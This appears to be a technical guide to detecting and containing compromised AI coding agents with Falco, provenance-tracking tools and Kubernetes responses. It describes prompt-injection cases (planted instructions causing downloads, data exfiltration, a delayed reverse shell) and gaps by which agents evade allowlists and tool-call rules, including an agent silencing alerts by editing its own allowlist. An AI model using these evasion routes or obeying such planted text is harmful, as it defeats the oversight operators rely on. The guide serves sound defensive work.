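Falco's *Default Macros* lists predefined conditions that any custom rule can use. This file doesn't use them because it loads before the default rules, and a macro must be defined before a rule can refer to it.

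If Falco can't find a process's parent, `proc.pexepath` is empty and none of the pairs match, so Falco raises an alert. The recording may also show start-up steps by the container runtime that need their own entries. Commands run in the container from outside will cause alerts too. An administrator's `kubectl exec`, which runs a command in a container, should be rare enough that an alert is welcome, but a health check may run every few seconds. The plugin released with Falco 0.44 no longer supports the fields for recognising health checks. The Falco project says those for liveness and readiness checks had been silently broken on two common runtimes, containerd and CRI-O, for more than six years. A health check over HTTP avoids these alerts because it doesn't start a program.

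Field names change, so the operator should check them against the installed version of Falco. The command `falco --list=syscall` prints every supported field, and since version 0.44 it can also print them as JSON, which makes the check easy to automate.

### Testing the rule and running it without responses

codeshrew's guide to monitoring coding agents recommends running `falco --validate` on a new rules file before restarting Falco. This finds spelling and syntax errors but not mistakes in logic, which are easy to make when copying rules between systems. For example, several of the guide's rules contain `container.id = host`, which is correct for agents on an ordinary workstation but would never match in a container.

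Falco's event-generator can test the logic. The operator describes a chain of processes and the rule that it should trigger, and the command `event-generator suite test` runs the chain and reports whether the rule fired. Templates allow one description to cover several chains. For the repair agent, these cases cover the main decisions:

| Process chain | Expected alert |
|---|---|
| Harness → bash → git | None |
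| Python → dash, with the command in the exception | None |
| Python → dash, with any other command | Unexpected spawn in repair agent |
| Git → dash | Unexpected spawn in repair agent |
| Tini → bash | Unexpected spawn in repair agent |
| Bash → a copy of git in `/tmp` | Drop and execute new binary in container |

The test container needs the same image name as the agent container. Otherwise the rule doesn't apply to it, and the cases that should produce no alert pass without testing the rule. Any stand-in program for the cases that should produce an alert should be part of the test image, because a file that the test creates in the running container would trigger the new-binary rule instead.

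The rule should then run on real tasks for a few weeks without any automatic response. If the forecast was 10 new pairs a day and 80 appear, the real tasks differ from the recorded ones in some way, and the operator should find out how before adding entries. For each alert, the team can allow the pair, change the image or the agent's instructions so that the pair doesn't recur, or keep the alert permanently. Approving a week's alerts in bulk would undo the earlier precautions, because production tasks include material from outside the team.

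This period also shows how many tasks an automatic response could interrupt. With 30 unlisted spawns a day, pausing the container each time could interrupt up to 30 of the day's 100 tasks. With 6, it could interrupt at most 6. The first automatic responses should cover only the pairs that have caused no false alerts, such as git starting a shell.

### When a shell or interpreter is on the list

The main weakness of this list is that it allows Python and bash. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction for the repair agent to download a program. The image has no download tool, so the model writes a few lines of Python that fetch code and run it inside the same process. The harness starts bash and bash becomes Python, just as when the agent runs the tests. Both pairs are on the list, so no alert appears.

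Bash has a milder version of the same problem because many of its commands are built into the shell and don't start another program. According to the description of Falco's default rule for detecting searches for private keys, there are many ways to read files with bash built-ins that could go unnoticed. An allowlist still detects unfamiliar programs and familiar ones in the wrong place, but it can't distinguish between two Python scripts.

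One partial remedy is to test the arguments. The operator could allow Python only if `proc.args[0]` is `-m` and `proc.args[1]` is `pytest`. Falco would then report the download script, but it would also report every short calculation that the agent does in Python, and the same tests when the agent runs `pytest` directly. The agent could still run arbitrary code with the approved arguments by editing `conftest.py`, a project file that pytest loads automatically.

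A list of forbidden arguments is even weaker. Rashidi describes an experiment in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 command denylists from GitHub, and an automated system tested the bypasses in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0 to 98.6 percent of the lists were fragile. A list of permitted commands is harder to bypass, but it also relies on text the model can choose.

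Conditions on the lineage are more robust because they use the parents that the kernel recorded. According to Falco, the field `proc.aexepath` without a number matches any ancestor, so a rule can report a shell anywhere below the projects' Python. Falco 0.44 introduced a similar rule, which looks for npm or a related program among the ancestors to report network tools that start during the installation of a JavaScript package. This approach is harder to apply to Python because pip is a script. A rule could search the ancestors' command lines for `pip install`, but it would miss `pip3 install`. Long lineages also depend on more events, and losing any one can break the match.

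Splitting the agent's work across separate containers shortens each list of expected processes. The harness could have its own container, in which tini starts one Python process and any further spawn triggers an alert. A second container could run the tests without network access, and a third could hold git and the only credential for the repository. Code that misbehaves in the tests then can't reach the credential. But the operator has to maintain three images and three lists, start more containers for each task and share the project's files between them. Those shared files can still carry harmful code from one container to another.

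File and network rules cover what a process does after it starts. A firewall for the whole container has to let the harness reach the model provider, so it usually lets the tests reach it too. Because the harness has a separate interpreter, a Falco rule can tell them apart by path. The projects' packages are already in the image, so the rule can report any outside connection from `/usr/local/bin/python3.12`. It would have reported the download script above. Tests that call real services would need exceptions, and the addresses behind a service may change.

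Falco's incubating rule that detects reads of another process's environment variables is a good candidate among file rules, because many harnesses keep their access keys in those variables. It can also be noisy, because some agents read other processes' variables themselves, as Claude Code did in grith's trace. File rules add the most to Falco's load, so an operator might begin with the network rule and add file rules for one or two valuable credentials.

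### Programs that were not in the image

Falco's stable rule "Drop and execute new binary in container" needs no list of programs. It fires with CRITICAL priority when a program starts from the container's writable layer, unless the operator has exempted the image or the activity. Guerra, Terzolo and colleagues explain in *Falco 0.34.0 a.k.a. "The Honeybee"* that this includes programs that came with the image but were modified after the container started.

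In the repair agent's container, which has no compiler and no package manager, this rule should almost never fire. It also covers a gap in the allowlist, which checks a program's path but not its contents. If an intruder gains enough privilege to replace `/usr/bin/git`, the path is still on the list, but the new file triggers an alert because it is in the writable layer.

For an agent that compiles code, the same rule is nearly useless without changes, because it detects the agent running an executable that the compiler has just written. If a C project's test suite builds 50 small programs and the agent runs the suite 20 times, that one task produces 1,000 critical alerts. Installing packages has a similar effect when a package contains a compiled program. Falco can report how long before the spawn the file last changed, but this doesn't help to separate harmless programs from malicious ones,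 since it may be a few seconds for both a freshly compiled test and a malicious download.

The rule also misses some new programs:

| What the agent runs | Does the rule fire? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A program it has just compiled | Yes | The executable is new |
| A Python or shell script it has just downloaded | No | The executable is the interpreter from the image |
| A program on a mounted volume | No | The volume is outside the container's writable layer |

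The last case matters because many operators mount the agent's workspace as a volume. The allowlist rule does catch such a program, because its path matches no entry. Other stable Falco rules cover programs that run from `/dev/shm`, a directory held in memory, or from a file that exists only in memory.

Falco provides two ways to reduce the noise. The list `known_drop_and_execute_containers` exempts an entire image, which for an agent is too much, because it would silence the rule for malicious programs as well. The macro `known_drop_and_execute_activities` can describe a narrower case. For a separate agent that builds C projects, it might look like this:

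```yaml
- macro: known_drop_and_execute_activities
  condition: >
    (container.image.repository = "registry.example.com/build-agent"
     and proc.pexepath = /usr/bin/make
     and proc.exepath startswith /build/out/)
  override:
    condition: replace
```

Unlike the allowlist file, this file has to load after the default rules because it replaces a macro they define. A process can still exploit the exemption if it can write to `/build/out/` and then get `make` to run the result. Compiling in a short-lived container without credentials or network access is safer, because a malicious program there has little to steal and can't send it anywhere.

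The Falco project suggests using its incubating rule for package managers alongside the new-binary rule in investigations. If an agent installs packages, an installation a few seconds earlier may explain where a new program came from, but it doesn't show that the package was safe. If the agent keeps installing the same packages, the operator should add them to the image, which removes the alerts and makes the tasks faster.

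### Keeping the list up to date

A routine image update can break the allowlist. If the new image contains Python 3.13, the tests run from `/usr/local/bin/python3.13`, and every test run causes an alert. Each new image should therefore trigger a new recording. Adding whatever appears in the alerts is quicker, but it means learning the allowlist from production again.

Most of this can be automated. After building an image, the build system runs the recorded set of tasks in the trusted setting, reduces the spawns to pairs and compares them with the current list. The reviewer sees only the differences, which may be two or three lines for a small update. The set should grow to include any task that caused a justified addition to the list, because a fixed set gradually stops resembling the agent's real work.

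The new list has to reach the nodes before the new image does. While both images are in use, the list contains both Python paths. Once the last old container has stopped, the operator removes the old path, since its entry would otherwise approve any file that a volume later places there. The operator also removes pairs that nobody has seen for several months, because each unused entry lets an intruder start a program without causing an alert.

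A new model or a new version of the harness calls for a new recording, even if the image stays the same. The model may run different commands, and the harness may start them differently. If the provider can update the model without notice, a sudden rise in unlisted spawns may be the first sign of an update.

The rule files should be in version control, with a named person approving each change and a reason beside each exception. The agent must not be able to write to that repository or approve its own additions. This needs particular care in companies where coding agents maintain much of the infrastructure, because an agent assigned to fix noisy alerts could silence one by adding the program that triggered it to the allowlist.

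## Linking a process to the agent's instructions

Suppose the repair agent's container runs `git push`. This is expected if a developer asked the agent to fix a test and upload the result. But if the developer only asked why the test was failing, the agent has changed a shared repository without permission, perhaps because of an instruction planted in a file. Falco raises no alert in either case, because the kernel events are identical and git is on the allowlist.

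To tell the two apart, an investigator has to trace the process back to the tool call that started it, and the tool call back to the user's request. Prempti helps by checking and recording each tool call before it runs. Three research prototypes work from the kernel instead. AgentSight matches the model's replies to later events, while AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden attach labels that spread from processes to files and back.

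### Checking a tool call before it runs

Prempti, which the Falco project still describes as experimental, applies Falco rules to tool calls instead of system calls. Grasso, in *Introducing Prempti*, explains how it handles each call:

1. A hook runs before the harness carries out the call.
2. An interceptor sends the details to Falco through a local socket.
3. Falco's rule engine compares them with the operator's rules.
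4. The matching rules produce a verdict of allow, deny or ask.
5. The interceptor returns the verdict, and the call proceeds, fails or waits for the user's answer.

Falco runs without its kernel driver here, so Prempti doesn't need root. Rules can test the tool's name, the command, the file path and the agent's working directory. This one would stop an agent from pushing:

```yaml
- rule: Deny git push
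  desc: Block the agent from uploading commits.
  condition: >
    tool.name = "Bash" and tool.input_command contains "git push"
  output: >
    This container may not push commits (%tool.input_command)
  priority: WARNING
  source: coding_agent
  tags: [coding_agent_deny]
```

The tag turns a match into a refusal, and the model receives the output text as the reason. Grasso recommends starting in monitor mode, which logs verdicts without enforcing them.

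The rule only compares text, so it would miss `git -C /work push`. One of the project's own examples, which blocks commands that pipe text into a shell, has similar gaps. Grasso's version matches `| sh`, with a space after the pipe, while the version CNCF published also matches `|sh`. Both would block the harmless command `cat file | sha256sum` because it contains `| sh`.

Prempti can't resolve the `git push` case by itself because its rules check the tool call, not the user's request. The "ask" verdict leaves the decision to the user, who knows what they asked for, but nobody is there to answer when a container runs tasks overnight.

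Prempti also doesn't record what a command does once it runs. In Grasso's example, an agent compiles a malicious program and starts it, and Prempti records the compiler command and `./main` but nothing that `main` does. Grasso also warns that a determined agent may find a route that the hook doesn't cover. Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* lists Claude Code as the only supported agent, with Codex next, so a company with its own harness would have to build an equivalent check.

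The most useful part of Prempti for investigators is its record of every tool call and verdict, which they can compare with the processes that followed.

### Matching model traffic to kernel events

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects the model's replies without any help from the harness. The harness uses an encryption library for its traffic with the model provider, so AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the library's `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` functions, where they copy requests before encryption and replies after decryption. Other eBPF programs record process spawns, file openings and connections, and discard events from outside the agent's process tree.

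A program outside the kernel then uses three signals to link each reply to the events it caused:

| Signal | Evidence for a link | When it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Process lineage | The process descends from the agent | The agent has made many calls, or another service started the process |
| Time | The event follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds | Several calls run at once, or the event comes later |
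| Arguments | A command, file name or address from the reply appears in the event | The command is inside a script, or the file name is a common one |

Suppose the model's reply contains the command `python3 -m pytest tests/test_dates.py` for the repair agent's harness to run. Bash starts under the harness 40 milliseconds later with the same text in its arguments, so lineage, timing and command text all link it to the reply. Eight seconds into the tests, pytest starts git. Only git's lineage, which runs through the bash process, still links it to the reply.

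AgentSight then sends the linked events to a second language model to check for actions that don't fit the task. In one test, the researchers asked an agent to build a C project whose documentation led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its goal.

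This summary is useful to an investigator, but it is a poor trigger for automatic containment. The second model reads text that an attacker may have written, so planted instructions could mislead it too. The agent also keeps working while the second model prepares its reply.

### Following a job that runs later

Neither lineage nor timing can link a program to the agent when the program starts long after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a delayed reverse shell, a command shell that someone else controls over the network. An attacker asks the agent to set up an hourly job. The agent writes a script and adds a line to the crontab, which lists jobs for the system's scheduler, cron. An hour later, cron starts a shell, which runs the script and opens the connection. The shell descends from cron, and the agent may no longer be running, so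 only the script and the crontab connect the shell to the agent.

AgentLoupe therefore labels the files. Like AgentSight, it reads model traffic at the encryption library. When it recognises a new prompt, it gives the thread that sent it a number, which serves as the label. The label then spreads at specific events:

| Event | Where the label goes |
|---|---|
| A labelled process creates a child | To the child |
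| A labelled process writes to a file | To the file |
| A process opens or runs a labelled file | To the process |
| A labelled process connects or sends data | To the socket |
| A process receives data from a labelled socket | To the process |

In the test, the script carried the label from the moment the agent wrote it. AgentLoupe recovered the label when the scheduler opened and ran the files, then attached it to the network connection that followed. The trace of 165 log entries led back to the request that had produced the script. The connection went to the same machine, not to a real attacker.

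In the second case, one session wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing guidance for coding agents. The instruction was to run a harmless test command in response to ordinary requests. A later, unrelated session read the file and ran the command. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file, using 126 log entries.

The repair agent's container has no scheduler, but shared files cause the same problem. If the agent edits `conftest.py` and a separate test container loads it ten minutes later, nothing in the test container's process tree points to the agent. A label on the file could preserve the link if both containers use the same kernel and the same copy of the file.

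### Tracking files without reading prompts

Agent-Warden, which reconstructed a chain through a renamed file in the test described earlier, does not read model traffic. It starts by marking the agent's first process. Cui and colleagues define four rules for spreading the mark:

1. **Process to child.** A new process inherits its parent's mark and keeps it when it loads another program.
2. **Process to file.** When a marked process successfully writes to an ordinary file, the file becomes marked. Renaming the file doesn't remove the mark.
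3. **File to process.** An unmarked process that reads from a marked file becomes marked.
4. **Child to parent.** When a marked process exits, its parent becomes marked.

If 1 stands for a marked process or file and 0 for an unmarked one, all four rules have the same form:

receiver's new mark = receiver's old mark OR source's mark

The result is 1 if either value on the right is 1, so a mark never returns to 0. Agent-Warden also records each step, which lets an investigator retrace the path. But the mark only shows that something is connected to the agent, so the investigator still needs the agent's log to find the request behind it.

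The fourth rule covers helper processes that finish within milliseconds. It deliberately marks too many processes, because it marks the parent even if the parent ignored the child's result. If the parent has already exited, the rule can mark the system's service manager instead. The first rule, taken literally, would mark every service that the manager starts afterwards.

The marks also disappear when the machine restarts and may disappear when the kernel runs short of memory. The prototype tracks ordinary reads and writes, but not memory-mapped files, pipes or network connections. AgentLoupe's labels do pass through network sockets.

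### What the tracking costs

Bao and colleagues measured AgentLoupe and AgentSight on the same machine, which had four processor cores. Claude Code carried out three tasks, and the researchers averaged five runs of each:

| Task | Time with no tool | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, labels not spreading | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 167.1 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
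| Writing code | 100.4 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compiling source code | 23.0 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

The negative figure can't be a real saving, so differences of a percentage point or two may be chance. The number of turns the agent took also varied between runs, which affects the total time. The rise from −0.1 to 7.7 percent in the compilation task is less likely to be chance. Compilers open and write many files, and AgentLoupe has to check or update a label each time.

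Zheng and colleagues ran their own test on another machine, with three runs per task, and found that AgentSight added 3.4 percent overhead to repository understanding, 4.9 percent to code writing and 0.4 percent to compilation. Both sets of results suggest that AgentSight adds less than 5 percent overhead to this kind of work.

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden without a model, using a program that ran 1,000 cycles of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files. On an x86-64 machine, the total time rose by 0.2 or 1.1 percent, depending on how Agent-Warden stored its marks. On a slower ARM64 machine, it rose by 3.5 percent with either method. These figures aren't directly comparable with AgentLoupe's, because the workloads differed and Agent-Warden tracks fewer kinds of events.

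Running one of these tools beside Falco adds its overhead to Falco's. On a node where Falco is already losing events, the extra load could make Falco miss more spawns, and that harm could outweigh the benefit of linking processes to the agent's instructions.

### Labels that spread too far

Suppose a backup program reads the repair agent's workspace every night. After it opens one labelled file, the program carries the label, and so does every file it writes. Any process that reads those files picks up the label too. After a few weeks, the label could be on many of the machine's files and processes. An investigator who found it on a suspicious process would learn almost nothing, because most harmless processes would also have it.

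*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) studies this problem, known as label creep, in simulated teams of agents. Certain tool calls introduced a "sensitive" label, and any agent that received labelled information kept the label permanently. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it. A security system might block these calls, so a high share means the agents can do less useful work.

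In tasks of 20 tool calls, 4 of them sensitive, sending all messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with letting agents communicate directly. Using more agents lowered the share, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. None of these designs stopped the labels from spreading, and the researchers conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Their simulation covered information passing between agents rather than Linux processes, but its labels followed the same OR rule as Agent-Warden's marks.

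*ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules on agents in the operating system, does not remove labels by default and leaves exceptions to a separate hierarchy of policies. *AgentKernel* (2026) rejects a single label for a whole session as safe but impractical for interactive agents, and instead labels each item in the agent's memory. It accepts that text may lose its label if an attacker obscures where the text came from.

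AgentLoupe starts a new label with each independent prompt and separately records its link to the old one. It does not replace a newer label with an older one, and operators can set labels to expire. Expiry reduces clutter at the risk of missing real links. If labels last 12 hours, a malicious job that the agent schedules for the next day will run without a label.

### Errors that nobody has measured

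A tracking tool can link a process to the wrong request, which could lead an investigator to blame the wrong user or stop the wrong task. It can also fail to link a harmful process to any request, leaving the process unexplained.

The published evidence doesn't include a rate for either. Bao and colleagues say that AgentLoupe's rates are unknown and that it still needs testing on real attacks. Zheng and colleagues give three case studies for AgentSight, and the Agent-Warden test repeated a single scenario of the researchers' own. These results show that the methods can work, but not how often a link will be right on a busy machine.

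Operators can measure how accurately a tool links processes to tasks before relying on it. They can run several tasks at once, have each start a harmless program with a distinctive argument, and count how often the tool assigns the program to the correct task. The test should include background processes, shared files and a job that runs an hour later. It should also include ordinary programs unrelated to any task, because a tool that assigns every program to a task will never miss a link but will make false ones.

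### The privacy cost of reading model traffic

AgentSight and AgentLoupe copy the text that passes between the harness and the model, including the user's prompts and the contents of any files the agent has read. Those files may contain passwords or customer records. The requests may also include the API key that the harness uses with the model provider. Anyone who can read the monitor's records can read all of this, so the monitor becomes a valuable target.

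Both tools also send their traces to a second model for analysis. If another company hosts that model, that company receives the traces too. If the harness shares an encryption library with other programs, the operator has to make sure the monitor doesn't also copy those programs' traffic.

Logs from the harness give the operator more control over what is recorded. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's exported logs include the length of a prompt by default, but not its text or the arguments of tool calls. The operator can add the prompt text and the tool arguments through separate settings. Anthropic warns that the tool details can be as sensitive as the session itself, and the logs may include the user's email address even without those details.

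The main argument for reading the traffic directly is that a compromised harness can falsify its own log. That may justify the loss of privacy on a few machines that handle only company code, but the loss is much harder to justify on developers' laptops, where people also ask agents personal questions. Running the harness outside the agent container helps protect its log without copying anyone's traffic.

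### A practical minimum

Most operators can establish a useful link between a process and the agent's instructions by joining the harness's log to Falco's alerts. The simplest step is to give each agent session its own container, so that the container's ID also identifies the session. King and colleagues tested this approach with a separate recorder in each container. They ran 30 sessions in groups of three and recorded 8,240 events, none of which appeared in another session's log.

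The platform that creates the container should record its ID together with the session's. Falco's `container.id` field holds only the first 12 characters of the container's ID, so a join on the full ID would fail. The harness then needs to log an identifier for each prompt and tool call, along with the time at which each call starts and ends. An alert matches a tool call if:

container IDs are equal, and call start ≤ spawn time ≤ call end

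Here is an example from the repair agent:

| Time | Log | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02.000 | Harness | Prompt 7: "Find out why the date test fails" |
| 10:14:09.310 | Harness | Tool call 19 starts: `python3 -m pytest` |
| 10:14:11.870 | Falco | Unexpected spawn: git started dash |
| 10:14:15.204 | Harness | Tool call 19 ends |

The alert fired during tool call 19. The user had asked for an explanation and the model had requested a test run, so neither had requested the shell that git started. The investigator should next find out who added the git hook and when.

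Claude Code already exports most of these fields. Its events carry `session.id` and `prompt.id`, and its tool events add `tool_use_id`. The event for a completed call also includes the call's duration, and subtracting that from the event's timestamp gives the approximate start time. Anthropic notes that a repository's settings can turn off a type of log unless the administrator has set that option elsewhere. Outsiders may be able to change the repositories an agent works on, so the operator should set the option in the managed settings file.

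Timestamps are less reliable when calls overlap or a background process outlives its call. If the harness and Falco run on different machines, their clocks also need to agree. Claude Code's tracing feature, which is in beta and off by default, partly solves this by giving each shell command an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`, which identifies the tool call that started the command. Child processes normally inherit the variable. Falco's `proc.env` field can print a single environment variable, so adding `%proc.env[TRACEPARENT]` to a rule's output should include the identifier in each alert. Operators should test this on their own version of Falco. A program can change or delete the variable, so operators should check missing or unexpected values against the timestamps and process lineage.

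Sysdig's commercial product supports a similar join by adding the agent's session ID to both tool events and system calls. Its documentation describes a tool call ID only for tool events, so linking a process to a specific call may still require timestamps.

Even linking a process only to the agent's session can improve detection. King and colleagues compared detectors that used application records, kernel records or both. On types of attack absent from the training data, seven of the ten detectors did best with both. XGBoost, a standard method, reached an AUROC of 0.850 with both, compared with 0.750 with the better single source. Which source worked better depended on the attack. When a tool secretly copied credentials into a log file, the average score was 0.586 with application records and 0.976 with kernel records. When an attack tampered with references in retrieved text, it was 0.906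 with application records and 0.703 with kernel records.

Some alerts will match no tool call. A background process from an earlier call may have caused them, or someone may have run a command in the container from outside. The harness's log may also be incomplete because of a fault or tampering. An unmatched alert should therefore get higher priority than the same alert during a known call. The harness should send each log entry off the machine immediately, because an intruder could otherwise add a matching entry afterwards.

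To preserve privacy, the operator can keep the prompts in a separate store and put only their identifiers in the alerts. An investigator then looks up only the prompts from the session being investigated, and the store records who accessed them.

The allowlist permits git, so `git push` needs an additional rule. The operator can record every push at a low priority and compare it with the user's request, but by then the commits have usually reached the server. If it is clear before the task starts that the user wants only an explanation, the platform can give that container a read-only credential for the repository.

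## How an alert triggers a response, and how fast

When git starts a shell in the repair agent's container, as in the earlier example, Falco raises an alert but doesn't stop the shell. To stop it, another program has to receive the alert, choose a response and send a request to the software that controls the container, and the shell may finish before then.

### From Falco to the Kubernetes API

Falco can send each alert over HTTP to Falcosidekick, a companion program that forwards alerts to chat channels, databases, paging systems and other services. Falcosidekick can forward them to Falco Talon, a response engine for Kubernetes. Falco removed its older gRPC output in version 0.44, so installations that used it have to switch to another output.

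Talon checks each alert against its own rules, which can match on the Falco rule's name, priority, tags and output fields. If a rule matches, Talon runs that rule's actions in order. One cause may produce several alerts, so Talon combines duplicates that arrive within five seconds.

Most of Talon's actions are requests to the Kubernetes API server, the central service that handles changes to a cluster. They usually apply to a pod, which is one or more containers that share a network address. The API server records the change and software on the node then carries it out, so a successful reply doesn't prove that the container has stopped.

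According to Falco Talon's *Actionners*, actions on pods require the alert to include the pod's name and Kubernetes namespace. The repair agent's rule doesn't list either field, so the operator should add `%k8s.pod.name` and `%k8s.ns.name` to the rule's output.

Both projects are still active, but Talon changes slowly. As of mid-2026, the newest Talon version Falco had announced was 0.3.0, from February 2025, although the installation package has since received a fix. Falco Talon's *Overview* warns that the tool does not suit complex workflows with conditions between steps. A response such as "delete the pod only if the recording shows a download" therefore needs a person or another program.

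### What each response stops

| Response | What it stops | What continues | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Nothing | Everything | None directly, but the process can delete its own traces |
| Kill the process | One process | Its parent, its children and the harness | The process's memory |
| Pause the container | Every process in the container | Other containers in the pod, and jobs set up elsewhere | None at first, though open connections may time out |
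| Cut the network | New connections, and sometimes existing ones | Local work, including deleting files | The traffic that would have followed |
| Delete the pod | Every container in the pod | Any replacement pod, and anyone using stolen credentials | Memory, the process list and the containers' writable layers |
| Cordon the node (bar new work from it) | New pods on that node | Everything already there | None |
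| Drain the node | The pods that Kubernetes moves off the node | Programs running directly on the host | The same as for deletion, for every pod removed |

Talon has no action for killing a single process or pausing a container. Its `exec` action can run the `kill` command inside a container that has a shell, but an intruder may have tampered with the container's programs. Commands that Talon runs in the container can also trigger the allowlist rule, and that alert could make Talon run them again. A Talon rule that runs commands in a pod should therefore match one exact combination of parent process and program, not every unexpected spawn.

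Some security products can pause or kill processes directly. Sophos' *Automated Response* describes a Linux sensor that pauses a process by sending it the SIGSTOP signal, and strongly recommends dry runs before using such responses in production. The signal doesn't pause the process's children, so if a shell has already started other programs, they keep running.

The kernel's cgroup freezer pauses a whole container and keeps its memory intact for investigators. The Kubernetes API has no pause request, so a privileged program on each node has to pause the container through the container runtime. The operator also has to account for health checks, because a paused container fails them and Kubernetes may then restart it and destroy the evidence.

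By default, Talon deletes a pod without allowing time for an orderly shutdown, although one example in its documentation allows 20 seconds. Douglas (2024) recommends graceful termination as a balance between stopping threats and keeping services stable, which makes sense for a web server with customers connected. The default is better for an agent container that an intruder may control, because waiting would give the intruder up to 20 more seconds.

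### Replacement pods and open connections

If a Deployment manages the agent's pod, Kubernetes replaces the deleted pod with another from the same image. The new agent may pick up the same task, read the same planted text and start the same shell. Talon would then delete that pod too, and the cycle could repeat for hours.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a single, rehearsed "kill switch" that revokes the agent's identity, scales it to zero pods, applies a quarantine network policy and ends its sessions at the gateway. It argues that revoking the identity is enough even if the pod keeps running, because in its design every route out of the pod passes through a checkpoint. In a container with direct internet access, a reverse shell would survive the revocation. Talon can't scale down a Deployment or revoke a credential by itself, but it can call a cloud function that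 does.

Applying a network policy to cut off a pod may not close connections that are already open, because Kubernetes leaves that behavior to the network plugin. If the plugin lets established connections continue, a reverse shell opened one second before the policy keeps working. The operator can test this by opening a long-lived connection from a test pod, applying the policy and checking whether data still gets through. If data still gets through, the response also has to pause or delete the affected pod.

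Kubernetes network policies also add to one another. If an existing policy lets the agent reach a package server, a second policy that permits nothing doesn't take that access away. One solution is to control network access with a label and write exactly one policy for each of its values. Changing the label from `agent` to `quarantine` then removes the old permissions:

```yaml
# Kubernetes: pods with this label may not send or receive traffic
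apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: quarantine
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      network: quarantine
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
---
# Falco Talon, in its own rules file
- action: Quarantine pod
  actionner: kubernetes:label
  parameters:
    labels:
      network: quarantine

- rule: Git started a shell
  match:
    rules:
      - Unexpected spawn in repair agent
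    output_fields:
      - proc.pexepath=/usr/bin/git, proc.exepath=/usr/bin/dash
  actions:
    - action: Quarantine pod
```

The Deployment must not use the same label to count its pods, or it will start a replacement as soon as the label changes.

Talon can also create a network policy itself, but operators should list the permitted addresses explicitly, because its documentation gives the default as `0.0.0.0/0`, which means every IPv4 address. If that is accurate, a policy without an explicit list may block nothing. The versions of this action for the network plugins Calico and Cilium block a single address instead, but the alert must contain that address, and a spawn alert usually doesn't.

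### Adding up the delay

total delay = event delivery + rule evaluation + forwarding + decision + action

The times in this example are illustrative:

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Event delivery | The event waits in the ring buffer until Falco reads it | 0.05 s |
| Rule evaluation | Falco compares it with the rules | 0.05 s |
| Forwarding | Falcosidekick passes the alert to Talon | 0.10 s |
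| Decision | Talon finds a matching rule | 0.10 s |
| Action | The API server accepts the request and the node carries it out | 2.70 s |
| Total | | 3.00 s |

Suppose each of the agent's shells lives for less than two seconds, and the response arrives three seconds after a suspicious shell starts. That shell has already exited, so it can't be killed, and its process ID could belong to a different process. The harness may also have started another shell. The response therefore has to act on the container or the agent's session, because these outlive the shell and can start the next command.

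Many processes are much shorter-lived. Labarussias's *Falco Talon v0.3.0* shows a recording in which one run of the package manager apt involved 11 execve calls in 0.13 seconds. A response that relies on a chain of network requests is too slow to stop such processes one at a time.

The Falco project says Talon reacts "in milliseconds", which is plausible for the time Talon takes to choose a response. In the project's example log, Talon received and matched an alert within the same second. A five-second network capture finished about seven seconds after the alert, so starting the capture and collecting the file added roughly two seconds.

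The API request is usually quick. *KubeFence* (2025) measured the requests needed to install five applications on Kubernetes. The full set for each application took less than half a second on average, even through an extra security proxy. The measurement ended when the API server replied, so it excludes the time a node needs to stop a container.

*Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection and Collaborative Containment* (2026) reports longer times for a system not based on Falco. Its full sequence took 2 seconds in a synthetic test and 15 seconds under operational conditions, and the containment action took 40 percent of the time in both cases. Before sending out the response, the system wrote the evidence to a database, which took 0.84 seconds in the synthetic test and 4 seconds under operational conditions. With Falcosidekick, an operator can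 send alerts to a database and to Talon separately, so containment doesn't wait for storage.

Bursts of events lengthen the early stages. In the earlier buffer example, a three-second burst delayed the last alert by six seconds before it left Falco. Falcosidekick can also become a bottleneck. Version 2.30.0 raised its throughput three to four times by reusing its HTTP client, according to NewReleases' *github falcosecurity/falcosidekick 2.30.0* (2024).

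None of these figures covers the whole path from a Falco event to a stopped container, so operators should measure that delay themselves. They can run a harmless program in a test container to send the time to an outside log every tenth of a second, and trigger a test alert as the program starts. The delay is the time between the first and last log entries. Operators should also run the test while the node is busy, because the slowest results matter more than the average.

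A process can send a password to another machine within three seconds. A response at that speed limits what an intruder does next, but the operator still has to replace any credential the process could read. Waiting for a person takes much longer. Help Net Security describes a ransomware campaign in which an AI agent diagnosed and fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds. At that rate, an agent could make about 19 such corrections if a reviewer took ten minutes to answer.

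### Blocking inside the kernel

The fastest response is to block the operation before it happens. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) explains that an eBPF program on a Linux Security Module hook runs before a sensitive operation completes and can block it by returning an error, while a program on a tracepoint can only observe. Falco's drivers use tracepoints, so no Falco rule can block a spawn.

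Tetragon, an eBPF tool, can enforce rules in two ways. It can override a call's return value, in which case the call never runs. It can also kill the process, but according to its documentation, this doesn't always stop the operation in progress. For example, data from a write may still reach the file.

Haesbaert, who writes for the security company Elastic, prefers the security hooks because the program receives an ordinary error instead of dying. He notes that support for the hooks was relatively new and mostly limited to x86-64 processors, which made killing the process a useful fallback. An agent can often recover from an error, because the harness returns it to the model. *ActPlane* also records the reason for a refusal so that the harness can pass it on. That information may lead the model to a permitted method, or to another way around the rule.

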